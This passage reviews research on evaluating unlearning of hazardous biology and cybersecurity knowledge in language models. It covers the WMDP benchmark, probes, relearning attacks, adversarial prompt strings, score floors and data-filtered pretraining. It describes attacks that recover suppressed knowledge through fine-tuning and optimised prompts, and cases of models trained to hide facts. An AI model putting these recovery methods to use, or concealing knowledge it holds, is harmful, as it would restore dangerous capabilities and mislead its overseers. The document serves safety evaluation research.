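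Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee an accuracy of 25%. In the earlier cheese example, a right option with probability 0.28 counted as much as one with 0.97. Lowering that probability from 0.97 to 0.28, with the rest shared equally among the other options, cuts the divergence from about 2.1 to about 0.002, so the model looks almost completely undecided. If it does this on every question, it still scores 100% on WMDP. Further training may randomise which option is slightly ahead and bring the score down to chance, but that score wouldn't show whether the model has lost the fact or only its tendency to favour the right option.

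## Tests for knowledge that remains behind a chance-level score

Researchers test whether a model that scores at chance (25%) on WMDP still has the hazardous knowledge by changing the questions or the model and checking whether accuracy rises. If it rises well above chance and the procedure could not have supplied the answers, the knowledge was still in the weights. If accuracy stays at chance, the knowledge may be gone, or the procedure may be too weak to bring it out.

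| Test | Result that indicates suppression | Why a negative result does not prove removal |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | The right letter is the most probable of the four, although the model would write something else | Unlearning may disturb the model before it retrieves the fact |
| Reworded questions | Accuracy rises with a new wording | A wording nobody has tried might work |
| Linear probes | A simple classifier can read the right answer from the activations | A fact can be in the weights without showing up in the activations |
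| Relearning | Training on some forgotten facts restores others | The model may hide each fact separately or resist fine-tuning |

### Option probabilities and reworded questions

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They scored the models on the biology part of WMDP in two ways. For output accuracy, they took the token the model would produce next and counted it as an answer only if it was A, B, C or D. For probability-based accuracy, they took the most probable of the four letters, as the standard WMDP procedure does. A model that knew the answers but declined to give them would score low on the first measure and high on the second.

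The two scores were strongly correlated, and the researchers conclude that refusals and badly formatted answers were not masking knowledge the models still had. They single out RMU and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance, which trains a model to withstand later fine-tuning) as robust.

However, their scoring rule gives every unreadable reply a score of 25%. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B produced a letter for only 40% of the questions and got about 40% of those right. Its output accuracy was therefore about

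0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 25% = 31%

Nearly half of the RMU model's score of about 30% comes from replies that contain no answer. If those replies counted as wrong, it would score 16%. Under this scoring rule, a model that never produces a letter scores exactly 25%, whatever it knows. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) also scored about 30%, but it produced a letter for 90% of the questions, so its score mostly reflects real answers.

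The rule also makes the correlation less informative. If a model rarely produces a letter and unlearning has scrambled its letter probabilities, both scores will be near 25%, but for different reasons. The 40% accuracy on readable answers is hard to explain by guessing, since on about 500 questions it would be nearly eight standard errors above chance. Jang and colleagues take this accuracy as evidence that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge, which fits poorly with their description of RMU as robust removal. Alternatively, RMU may have hardly disturbed the model on questions that don't resemble the hazardous text, and these may be the ones it still answered normally.

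The researchers also reworded the questions by turning them into conversations or poems, translating them, removing technical terms or putting irrelevant text in front of them. One kind of irrelevant text raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%. This is good evidence of suppression, because the added text was unrelated to biology and could not have taught the model the answers. No other method showed a comparable gain. But TAR and three other methods also lowered scores on a short version of MMLU, so rewording may have raised their accuracy less partly because they had damaged the model in general.

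### Linear probes

To build a probe, a researcher records the model's activations at one layer for many questions and trains a simple classifier to predict the right option from them. She then tests the classifier on other questions. If it does well, the activations at that layer contain information about the answer, even if the model outputs a different one.

Jang and colleagues found no meaningful information about the answers in the activations of the RMU model. In the ELM model, the irrelevant text that restored accuracy also let the probes read knowledge that had been obscured. A researcher who had probed ELM only with the original questions could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

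Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes can find information in activations but can miss information stored in the weights. In RMU models, for example, later layers may still store the facts but can't retrieve them from the disturbed activations, so a probe finds nothing. Deeb and Roger note that people have extracted knowledge from RMU models with hand-written prompts even though probes on those models fail.

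### Relearning from independent facts

Deeb and Roger define removal by what the weights reveal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, the training data would have been different, and so would the original model's weights. After complete removal, the answer should make no predictable difference to the weights:

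I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, and Y is the right answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can directly calculate how much knowledge remains in a large model after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the forgotten facts at random into five equal parts, fine-tune the unlearned model on four of them and test it on the fifth. If unlearning only suppressed the model's output of such facts, training on four parts should also restore accuracy on the fifth. If the facts are gone, accuracy on the fifth part should stay near chance.

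This reasoning works only if the facts are independent. Suppose a model has forgotten cheese-making, and the attacker trains it on the sentence "Rennet makes milk set into curd." The model will then be able to say what cheesemakers add to milk to form curd, even if it had lost the fact, because the attacker has just taught it. The founding years of 50 small dairies, by contrast, are independent. Someone who learns 40 of them still can't work out the other ten, so if training on the 40 raises the model's accuracy on the ten, the information must already have been in the weights.

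Deeb and Roger therefore built WMDP-Deduped, which keeps 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They removed questions that test a skill and questions that seemed to cover the same facts. They also used the dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions split so that the training and test sets shared no subjects, and the birth years of invented people.

They unlearned these facts with RMU, with gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and with training on wrong answers. They measured the result with

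recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same fine-tuning)

For everything the models had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88%. This slightly overstates how much knowledge remained, because even complete removal would not give a rate of zero. If the original model scored 70% after fine-tuning, a model that could only guess would score 25%, for a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. A rate of 88% would then correspond to an accuracy of about 62%, which is still far above chance.

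In the experiment with historical dates, unlearning with RMU at high strength lowered accuracy on the retain set to 25%, yet fine-tuning still restored most of the forgotten dates. A model can thus be damaged enough to score at chance on everything and still have the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. Fine-tuning also recovered most of the lost accuracy of the RMU model that Li and colleagues released. RMU's resistance to probes and rewordings therefore does not mean that it removes knowledge.

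The results differed for the invented birth years, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning before applying unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to erase. If so, success on TOFU, where the model also learns about invented authors by fine-tuning, may be weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

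A low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge was removed either. If a model hid each fact in a separate part of its weights, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a milder version of this problem. They made a model hide the birth years of some invented people while still giving those of others, which lowered accuracy on the hidden years to 35%. Fine-tuning raised it to 83%.

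*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's post about the paper, describes current methods as closer to refusal training than to removal. A commenter objects that the test may be too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter were perfectly removed, the shape of the gap left behind might let the model recover the rest after a little training on the subject. The reply is that an attacker could exploit such a gap too. The discussion also raises the opposite worry, that a model might resist all fine-tuning but reveal the facts when given a password, in which case the test would wrongly indicate that they were gone.

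### Similar scores before relearning, different scores after

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the same design with a further filtered version of WMDP-Deduped. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned each resulting model on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%.

| Method | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after relearning | Biology, before | Biology, after relearning |
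|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking moves the output of certain layers on hazardous text away from the original output. CIR filters the training updates, and MCU (Minor Component Unlearning) is the researchers' own addition. On cybersecurity, RMU and the full combination were less than three points apart before relearning but 23 points apart afterwards. The combination without MCU had the lowest score before relearning, 20.2%, so a developer who treated lower scores as better would have chosen it, even though it recovered more than the full combination did.

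Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the directions in which unlearning moves the activations. Activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions that many texts share, and much less along a large number of minor ones. Most unlearning methods change mainly the dominant directions, and relearning easily reverses those changes. In the researchers' simplified model, the share of the change that relearning reverses in a direction with variance σ² is about

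1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones.

After relearning, biology accuracy was 29.7% without MCU and 26.4% with it. The test sets contained fewer than 157 questions, so this difference is too small to rank the two methods with confidence. The 26.4% result also doesn't show whether MCU removed the knowledge or only made this kind of fine-tuning less effective. The researchers note that they did not test other ways of recovering knowledge, such as hostile prompts.

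### The information-injection objection

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a test may put into the model the information it then seems to detect. They support this with experiments on fine-tuning and prompts.

The fine-tuning test used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each author. Phi-1.5 was trained on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested on the others, which were about different authors. The model came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors, yet its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The invented lives may have had patterns in common, or the model may have learned something about how the questions were written. If an unlearned model had shown the same rise, a researcher might have taken it as proof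 of suppressed knowledge.

With prompts, the objection concerns attacks in which a computer searches for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when it is placed before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate how much information such a string could carry. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 biology questions takes about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 0.55 × 2). The string could therefore, in principle, contain all the answers that the attack appears to recover.

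This calculation shows only that the string has enough room. In the attack Feng and colleagues discuss, the search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. However, the search also favoured strings that brought the unlearned model's activations closer to the original model's. Since the original model answers many of the other questions correctly, this could have added more information to the string. To show that injection can happen, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP biology answers, then used this copy to search for a string. Placing that string before the questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This supports their point but doesn't prove it, because the ordinary model had never undergone unlearning and the string may have helped it use knowledge it already had.

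They also found that apparent recovery depends on how the model has to answer. On WMDP biology, one such string gave an unlearned model 53.9% accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 26.3% when the model wrote its answers freely. After fine-tuning, accuracy also recovered when they compared letters, but much less when they compared the average token probability of each full answer, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. A model that favours the right letter but can't produce the answer may be of little use to an attacker.

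Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test could add, test several answer formats, and check for memorisation with a compression test. The compression test looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce a given text. If a prompt much shorter than the text is enough, the model must have supplied the rest. Finding such a prompt is strong evidence that the information is present, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is absent, because a model can know a fact without having memorised the sentence that states it.

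### Controls that answer the objection

The most direct control is to apply the same procedure to a model that never had the knowledge. When Deeb and Roger did this with the invented birth years, the model's accuracy after fine-tuning was at most 31.2%. Random guessing on 157 questions would score between 18% and 32% about 95% of the time, so the training data contained little or nothing that helped with the held-out years.

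Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this control on image classifiers, which they could retrain from scratch for comparison. The forget set was unusual aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10. Several unlearning methods left forget accuracy at about 50%, the same as the retrained model's. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the retain set alone. The unlearned models' forget accuracy rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at 50%. Both had the same fine-tuning, so the recovered knowledge could not have come from it. For typical pictures, which a retrained model recognises anyway, the researchers found no such contrast.

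Researchers also need a retrained model when they fine-tune on the forget set itself, as in *BLADE* (2026) and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026). Any model would learn the material this way, so the test is whether the unlearned model learns it faster than the retrained one. On TOFU, the second paper's method resisted relearning better than older methods but not as well as retraining.

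For WMDP, the closest equivalent would be to run the same relearning on a data-filtered model. Suppose fine-tuning raises an unlearned model from 26% to 58% and a data-filtered model from 30% to 38%. Only the 20-point difference between the final scores is evidence that the unlearned model had kept some knowledge. Without this comparison, one can't rule out that fine-tuning on hundreds of WMDP questions teaches a model how the question writers tend to phrase right answers, which could happen even if questions that share facts were removed.

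Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is small. After the same fine-tuning, their most resistant model, which used MCU, scored 26.4% on the held-out biology questions, compared with 49.8% for the RMU model. Such patterns can therefore account for little of RMU's recovery, unless MCU also prevented the model from learning them.

Another control is to fine-tune on material unrelated to the forgotten topic. Feng and colleagues prefer relearning from the retain set for this reason. They cite an earlier experiment in which training on a handful of retain-set examples raised an RMU model's score on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. So few examples could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions. Arithmetic problems would be even less likely to teach those answers, so a rise in the biology score after training on them would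 show that the knowledge had survived. An equal rise in MMLU would suggest that unlearning had damaged the model generally instead of suppressing one topic.

### Honesty after unlearning

These tests look for retained knowledge, but users of an unlearned model also need to know whether its responses will make clear when it lacks an answer. Gu and colleagues call an unlearned model honest if its responses stay useful and truthful on retained subjects and consistently acknowledge ignorance on forgotten ones. None of the nine methods they tested met this standard. RMU did best overall, but when asked about the painkiller Vioxx, the RMU model gave a made-up description. NPO produced repeated, meaningless tokens.

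The researchers measure how often a model declines a question about the forgotten topic, and then ask again. Their combined score is

share declined twice = (share declined the first time) × (share of those declined again)

Gu and colleagues count a refusal as honest only if the model repeats it in the follow-up. A model that declines 60% of the questions and repeats two-thirds of those refusals therefore scores 40%. They also compare refusals with accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. A model trained to reply "I don't know" refused often but still answered these questions fairly accurately, so its refusals masked knowledge it still had.

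Like Reisizadeh and colleagues, they added an "I don't know" option to the multiple-choice questions, but they also checked whether its meaning mattered. In one control, they replaced the option's text with an irrelevant remark about the weather in California. In another, they shuffled the order of the options. Some models unlearned with gradient ascent or related methods, such as NPO, had often chosen "I don't know" when it was always in the same position. After shuffling, these models chose it at about the chance rate, so they had been responding to its position.

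Gu and colleagues propose ReVa, a further step that trains an RMU model to acknowledge what it has forgotten. On the forgotten topic, the resulting model declined questions twice in a row at almost double the rate of the next-best method. This makes the model less misleading for ordinary users, but it can't show that RMU removed the knowledge, because a model can learn to decline questions it could still answer.

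## Audits of the WMDP questions and the lowest score to expect

Even a model with no hazardous knowledge may score above 25% on WMDP. Some questions have options that hint at the answer, others are about harmless facts the model should keep, and many cybersecurity questions depend on knowledge that the forget set doesn't contain. Researchers have counted the questions with each of these problems. These counts can be used to estimate the score floor, the lowest accuracy to expect from a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge but keeps its other knowledge and test-taking skill.

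### Options that give away the answer

The clearest example comes from TOFU, whose authors are invented, so no model can know about them before training on it. Easley and Farquhar (2025) found in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, got well over 63% of TOFU's multiple-choice questions right without that training. One question asks how a novelist uses her Chilean background. The right option mentions Chile's history and culture, while the five wrong ones mention places such as Japan and Russia, and most even include a statement that they are mistaken. Random guessing on a six-option question like this would be right 17% of the time.

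The hints in WMDP are less obvious. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. They also gave three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's stated knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP's release, so it probably hadn't memorised the published answers.

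All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If their successes had been independent, they would have all been right on only about 179 (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 × 1,273). The same questions were evidently easy for all of them.

Exam writers have long known about such problems. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites a list of 19 common flaws in multiple-choice questions, one of which concerns the length of the wrong options. The cybersecurity questions also show signs of this flaw. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of them after an attack meant to restore forgotten knowledge. The right option was the longest in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only 14% of the other seven. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore have been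 better guessing. However, the sample is small, and a gap this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

A model that does well without seeing the question may be using knowledge and reasoning rather than a trick. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on three other exams, including MMLU, and read samples of the models' written reasoning. Sometimes a model relied on a superficial cue, such as which number was "messiest". More often it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or worked out what the question must have been. On MMLU, when a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the original 77% of the time if it then answered correctly and 13% if it answered wrongly. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed exam questions, therefore treats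 success without the question as less of a problem if the model can reconstruct what was asked.

These strategies affect the lowest score to expect differently, because successful unlearning should stop a model from recalling hazardous facts but leave it able to pick the longest option or use general biology to rule out false statements. It is often hard to tell which strategy a model has used. For example, one of the 405 questions asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses multiply, and the right option is both the longest and the only one that agrees with a textbook account of the virus.

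### The robust subset and the cloze subset

O'Brien and colleagues made two smaller tests from the biology questions. For the robust subset, they removed the 405 shortcut questions, which left 868. This mainly corrects for hints that several models can use without reading the question. Their baseline model, trained on unfiltered data, scored 52.8% on the full test, 73.3% on the shortcut questions and 43.2% on the robust subset.

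The robust subset still contains some hints. Llama 3.3 answered about 696 questions correctly from the options alone, so after the removal of 405 it was still right on about 291 of the remaining 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. These figures probably understate the problem, because the filter relied on these three models' answers, and another model might use hints that one of them missed. The filter also removes sound questions if all three models chose the right option using knowledge of biology.

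*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses almost the same name, "WMDP-Bio-Robust", for a different set of 811 reworded questions. Rewording makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised questions but doesn't necessarily remove hints from the answer options, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

For the cloze subset, the model sees the question without any options. The researchers then measure how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation, one at a time, and count the most probable as its choice. For the earlier question about cheese, they would compare the probabilities of "Rennet", "Cornflour", "Baking soda" and "Gelatine" after the same question. Each answer's score is

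(1/L) × Σ log p(token), summed over the tokens of the answer

where L is the answer's length. Without this division, long answers would be at a disadvantage, because every additional token lowers the total.

Some questions make no sense in this form. One has "Both A and C" as an option, and another asks which of four genes would have the worst effect. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 such questions and removed them, which left 1,076.

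The cloze format prevents the model from comparing the options and picking out the longest one or the odd one out. A model can still favor an answer that merely sounds plausible, as one trained only on cookbooks might favor "rennet". At least 208 of the 405 shortcut questions must also be in the cloze subset, since the researchers removed only 197 questions. Dividing by length may not remove every effect of length, because long answers often contain many predictable words.

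Neither subset corrects for the position of the right answer. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares report that the first option is correct in 26.6% of the cybersecurity questions, which slightly favours a model that always answers A. They asked each question four times, moving the options along by one place each time, so that a model that always gives the same letter averages exactly 25%. The commercial model they tested gave different answers to 37.4% of the cybersecurity questions across the four versions, although its overall accuracy varied by less than one percentage point.

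### Harmless questions and a formula for the floor

A WMDP question can also be sound but harmless. Easley and Farquhar report that human raters reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One is about which command changes a file's permissions, and another is about which program compresses files. A model that has forgotten how to attack computers should still be able to answer these.

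The researchers used this count to estimate the best result that unlearning could achieve with Gemma 2 9B, which originally scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions. They assumed that an ideal unlearned model would guess on the 108 dangerous questions and still get 58% of the harmless ones right:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

They consider 58% a cautious assumption because the harmless questions tend to be more basic than the others. If the model answered all 20 harmless questions correctly, its score would be (27 + 20) / 128, or about 37%.

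The same calculation works for any division of the test into types of question, provided that each question belongs to only one type:

score floor = Σ sᵢ × aᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of questions of type i, and aᵢ is the accuracy to expect on them from a model without the hazardous knowledge. The value of aᵢ is 25% for questions with no hints, 33% if general knowledge can rule out one wrong option, and 50% if it can rule out two.

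Both parts of the formula are uncertain for the cybersecurity questions. The raters judged 15.6% of their 128-question sample harmless, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 23% for the share in the whole test. This interval assumes that the sample was random, and other raters might classify the questions differently. The floor also depends on how much the model knows about computers in general. The next table assumes that the model guesses on all the other questions.

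| Accuracy on harmless questions | Floor if 10% are harmless | Floor if 15.6% are harmless | Floor if 23% are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 26.9% | 28.0% | 29.4% |
| 58% | 28.3% | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| 100% | 32.5% | 36.7% | 42.3% |

A floor calculated for one model therefore doesn't apply to another. Zephyr-7B, for example, originally scored 44.0% on cybersecurity, which gives a floor of 28.0% if it does no better on the harmless questions than on the rest. After Li and colleagues applied RMU, it scored 28.2%. By this standard, RMU had removed almost everything it should have. But Deeb and Roger recovered most of that model's lost accuracy by fine-tuning, so reaching the floor is no better proof of removal than reaching 25%.

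Easley and Farquhar say their own method, LIRA, achieves optimal forgetting, partly because it lowered Gemma's accuracy to 37%, the top of their range. But they had set training to stop once accuracy fell below 38%, so the match largely reflects that stopping rule. RMU lowered the same model's accuracy by 24 points, to about 34%, also within the range. Easley and Farquhar prefer LIRA for other reasons, including that RMU often made the model write nonsense.

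For biology, one can apply the formula to the shortcut questions. They make up 31.8% of the test, and the baseline model of O'Brien and colleagues got 73.3% of them right. If a model kept all of that accuracy after losing its hazardous knowledge and guessed on the rest, it would score

0.318 × 73.3% + 0.682 × 25% ≈ 40%

If the model could only rule out two wrong options in each shortcut question, it would score about 33%. If it couldn't use the shortcuts at all, it would score 25%. These results leave out harmless questions, which the raters counted only in cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity estimates leave out shortcuts. A full estimate for either subject would need counts of harmless questions and shortcuts from the same set of questions, because a harmless question can also contain a shortcut.

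### Questions that the forget set does not answer

Even if every question tested dangerous knowledge and had no hints, removing the influence of the forget set might not lower a model's accuracy to 25%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes the biology questions as derived from PubMed papers, which suggests that the forget set contains the answers. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching the forget set for words from each correct answer, using only words of at least seven characters and leaving out very common ones. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

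A shared word doesn't mean that the document answers the question. Hu and colleagues examined the first five matches in cybersecurity and found that four were coincidences. In a question about Windows passwords, for example, the right answer contains the word "special", and the match was "specially" in a document about memory on Android phones. The one relevant document showed how to use a command that the answer requires, though with a different setting. From this, they estimate that the forget set teaches the answers to only 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions.

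This estimate is very rough. Finding one genuine match in a sample of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 62%, which would put the share of questions between 2% and 29%. The keyword search can also miss real overlap. For example, *chmod*, the command for changing file permissions, has only five letters, so the search would miss a document that explained it if the answer contained no words longer than that.

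The 92.9% for biology needs the same caution, since the researchers did not check any of those matches by hand. A larger collection also produces more accidental matches, and the biology forget set that O'Brien and colleagues used has 24,453 documents, compared with the 1,000 that Hu and colleagues list for cybersecurity. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning from the original documents carried over poorly to the test questions, particularly in biology and with methods other than RMU, so it used a language model to turn the documents into questions and answers and trained on those instead. Easley and Farquhar did the same for cybersecurity because many documents were copies of GitHub pages with at most three useful sentences among menus and buttons.

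This mismatch affects the choice of target. Suppose a developer retrained Zephyr-7B, which scores 44% on the cybersecurity questions, after removing only these documents. If they were the sole source for 15% of the questions, and accuracy on those fell from 44% to 25%, the overall score would drop by less than three points, to about 41%, because the model could learn the answers to the other questions from other documents. SHRED, which trains a model to stop producing the least predictable words in the forget set, lowered the cybersecurity score by a similar amount, about three to five points.

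To bring the cybersecurity score near 25%, a method must therefore remove or suppress much more than the model learned from the forget set. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, this is unlearning a topic rather than untraining particular examples, and it may be what the developer wants for hazardous knowledge. But part of the drop in score may come from general damage to the model, as Hu and colleagues point out. One WMDP question asks for the output of a short program, which a good programmer can work out without knowing about attacks. A model that can no longer answer it may also have become worse at ordinary programming.

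All these audits can estimate from the questions how many contain hints, are harmless or fall outside the forget set. The accuracies in the formula remain assumptions, because a model won't necessarily use every hint. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on biology after RMU, although always picking the longest option would have scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtered models give a more direct measurement of the floor, and they scored about 34% even on the robust subset.

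## Language models pretrained without the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained one language model on ordinary text and several others on the same text with documents on hazardous biology removed. The scores of these filtered models are the closest published measurement of a retrained model's accuracy on WMDP. The two main filtered models answered about 40% of the biology questions correctly, far above the 25% that many unlearning methods aim for.

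### The models and the filters

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were English web pages. For the last 50 billion, the researchers added academic papers, Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer material, partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score enough for filtering to reduce it. They trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the biology questions and used the rest of their budget to train the filtered versions.

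The filters start from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and the researchers kept those with at least 40% of their occurrences in these papers. The strong filter removes every document that contains two or more blocked terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the last.

The weak filter works the same way in the first phase. In the last phase, a small classifier checks the documents that the blocklist has flagged and keeps the harmless ones, so the filter removes only 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others that had passed the classifier, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. They also repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

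Even the most compute-intensive filter added less than 1% to the computation. Pretraining was far more expensive than filtering, and the contract for all the runs came to $476,000, which helps explain why papers on unlearning rarely include a reference model pretrained without the hazardous text.

### Scores on four sets of questions

| WMDP biology questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
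|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| 868 robust questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| 1,076 cloze questions | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |

The first three rows come from the paper's comparison of question types, and the cloze scores come from its table of filter combinations. The second table gives slightly different robust scores of 42.97%, 35.37% and 33.99%. The strong filter's scores in the first table are also slightly inconsistent, since its shortcut and robust scores would average 39.3%, not 39.91%. The weak filter's scores are consistent, so the calculations below use them.

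The weakly filtered model did better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions, scoring about six standard errors above chance even on the robust subset. On the cloze questions, which don't show the options, both filtered models score between 22.4% and 27.6%, the range that covers about 95% of guessers.

The weakly filtered model's overall score of 41% is close to the 40% floor calculated earlier for a model that keeps all its accuracy on the shortcut questions and guesses on the rest, but it didn't follow that pattern. It lost 17 points on the shortcut questions, so the unfiltered model must have answered some of them with knowledge from the removed documents. It also scored nine points above chance on the robust questions, so general biology or remaining hints must help with some of those.

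### How much a 25% target would say the model has forgotten

Suppose a developer treats 25% as complete forgetting and measures progress by how much of the distance to 25% a model has covered. For the weak filter, the result on all the questions is

(52.79 − 41.16) / (52.79 − 25) ≈ 42%

By this measure, a model that read almost none of the hazardous text still has more than half of the hazardous knowledge. The result varies widely by question type.

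| Questions | Points lost through weak filtering | Points between the unfiltered model and 25% | Share "forgotten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.63 | 27.79 | 42% |
| Shortcut | 16.54 | 48.33 | 34% |
| Robust | 9.33 | 18.20 | 51% |
| Cloze | 9.57 | 11.34 | 84% |

All four results describe the same model, so the right target depends on the format of the test. For a model like this one, the target is about 41% on the full multiple-choice test, 34% on the robust subset, and close to 25% on the cloze questions. Much of the difference comes from the answer options, which let a model without the specialist knowledge compare answers and rule some out.

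The unfiltered model scored only 36% on the cloze questions, 11 points above chance, so an error of one standard error (about 1.3 points) in the filtered model's score would change the 84% by about 12 percentage points. The cloze format can also fail to detect knowledge. Gemma 3 4B scored 61% on the full test, eight points more than the unfiltered model, but did no better on the cloze questions. A model without the knowledge should therefore score near 25% on the cloze questions, but some models that have the knowledge may also score low.

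Some successful unlearning results look like over-forgetting when compared with the data-filtered models. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) ranks methods by how close their WMDP scores are to 25%. Its own method lowered a model's biology score from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. The method was much more selective than those that reached chance in Wang and colleagues' comparison. But 27.3% is 14 points below the weakly filtered model's score, even though the model started out stronger than O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered one. The method trains the model towards safe responses prepared in advance, so the low score may come from learning those responses rather than from losing the facts.

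Deeb and Roger largely restored the accuracy of an RMU model that had scored about ten points below the filtered models. So a model can score below the retrained level and still have the knowledge that a retrained model would lack.

### Circuit breaking under further training

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to the finished model trained on unfiltered data. Like RMU, circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous material. A second version adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to make the safeguard robust to such disturbances.

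The models with circuit breaking scored lower than the filtered models on the robust multiple-choice questions, but slightly higher on the cloze questions. A developer who looked only at multiple-choice accuracy would have chosen circuit breaking.

Further training reversed that ranking. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The filtered models are the control that most relearning tests on WMDP lack. Since they did not improve, the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking had almost certainly stayed in the weights.

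In a harsher test, the researchers trained the models on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Because this material teaches the hazardous subject, the test measures how easily a model can acquire the knowledge, not just whether it still has it. The filtered models resisted this training best. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps.

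Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That goes further than the paper, where the researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. The researchers expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

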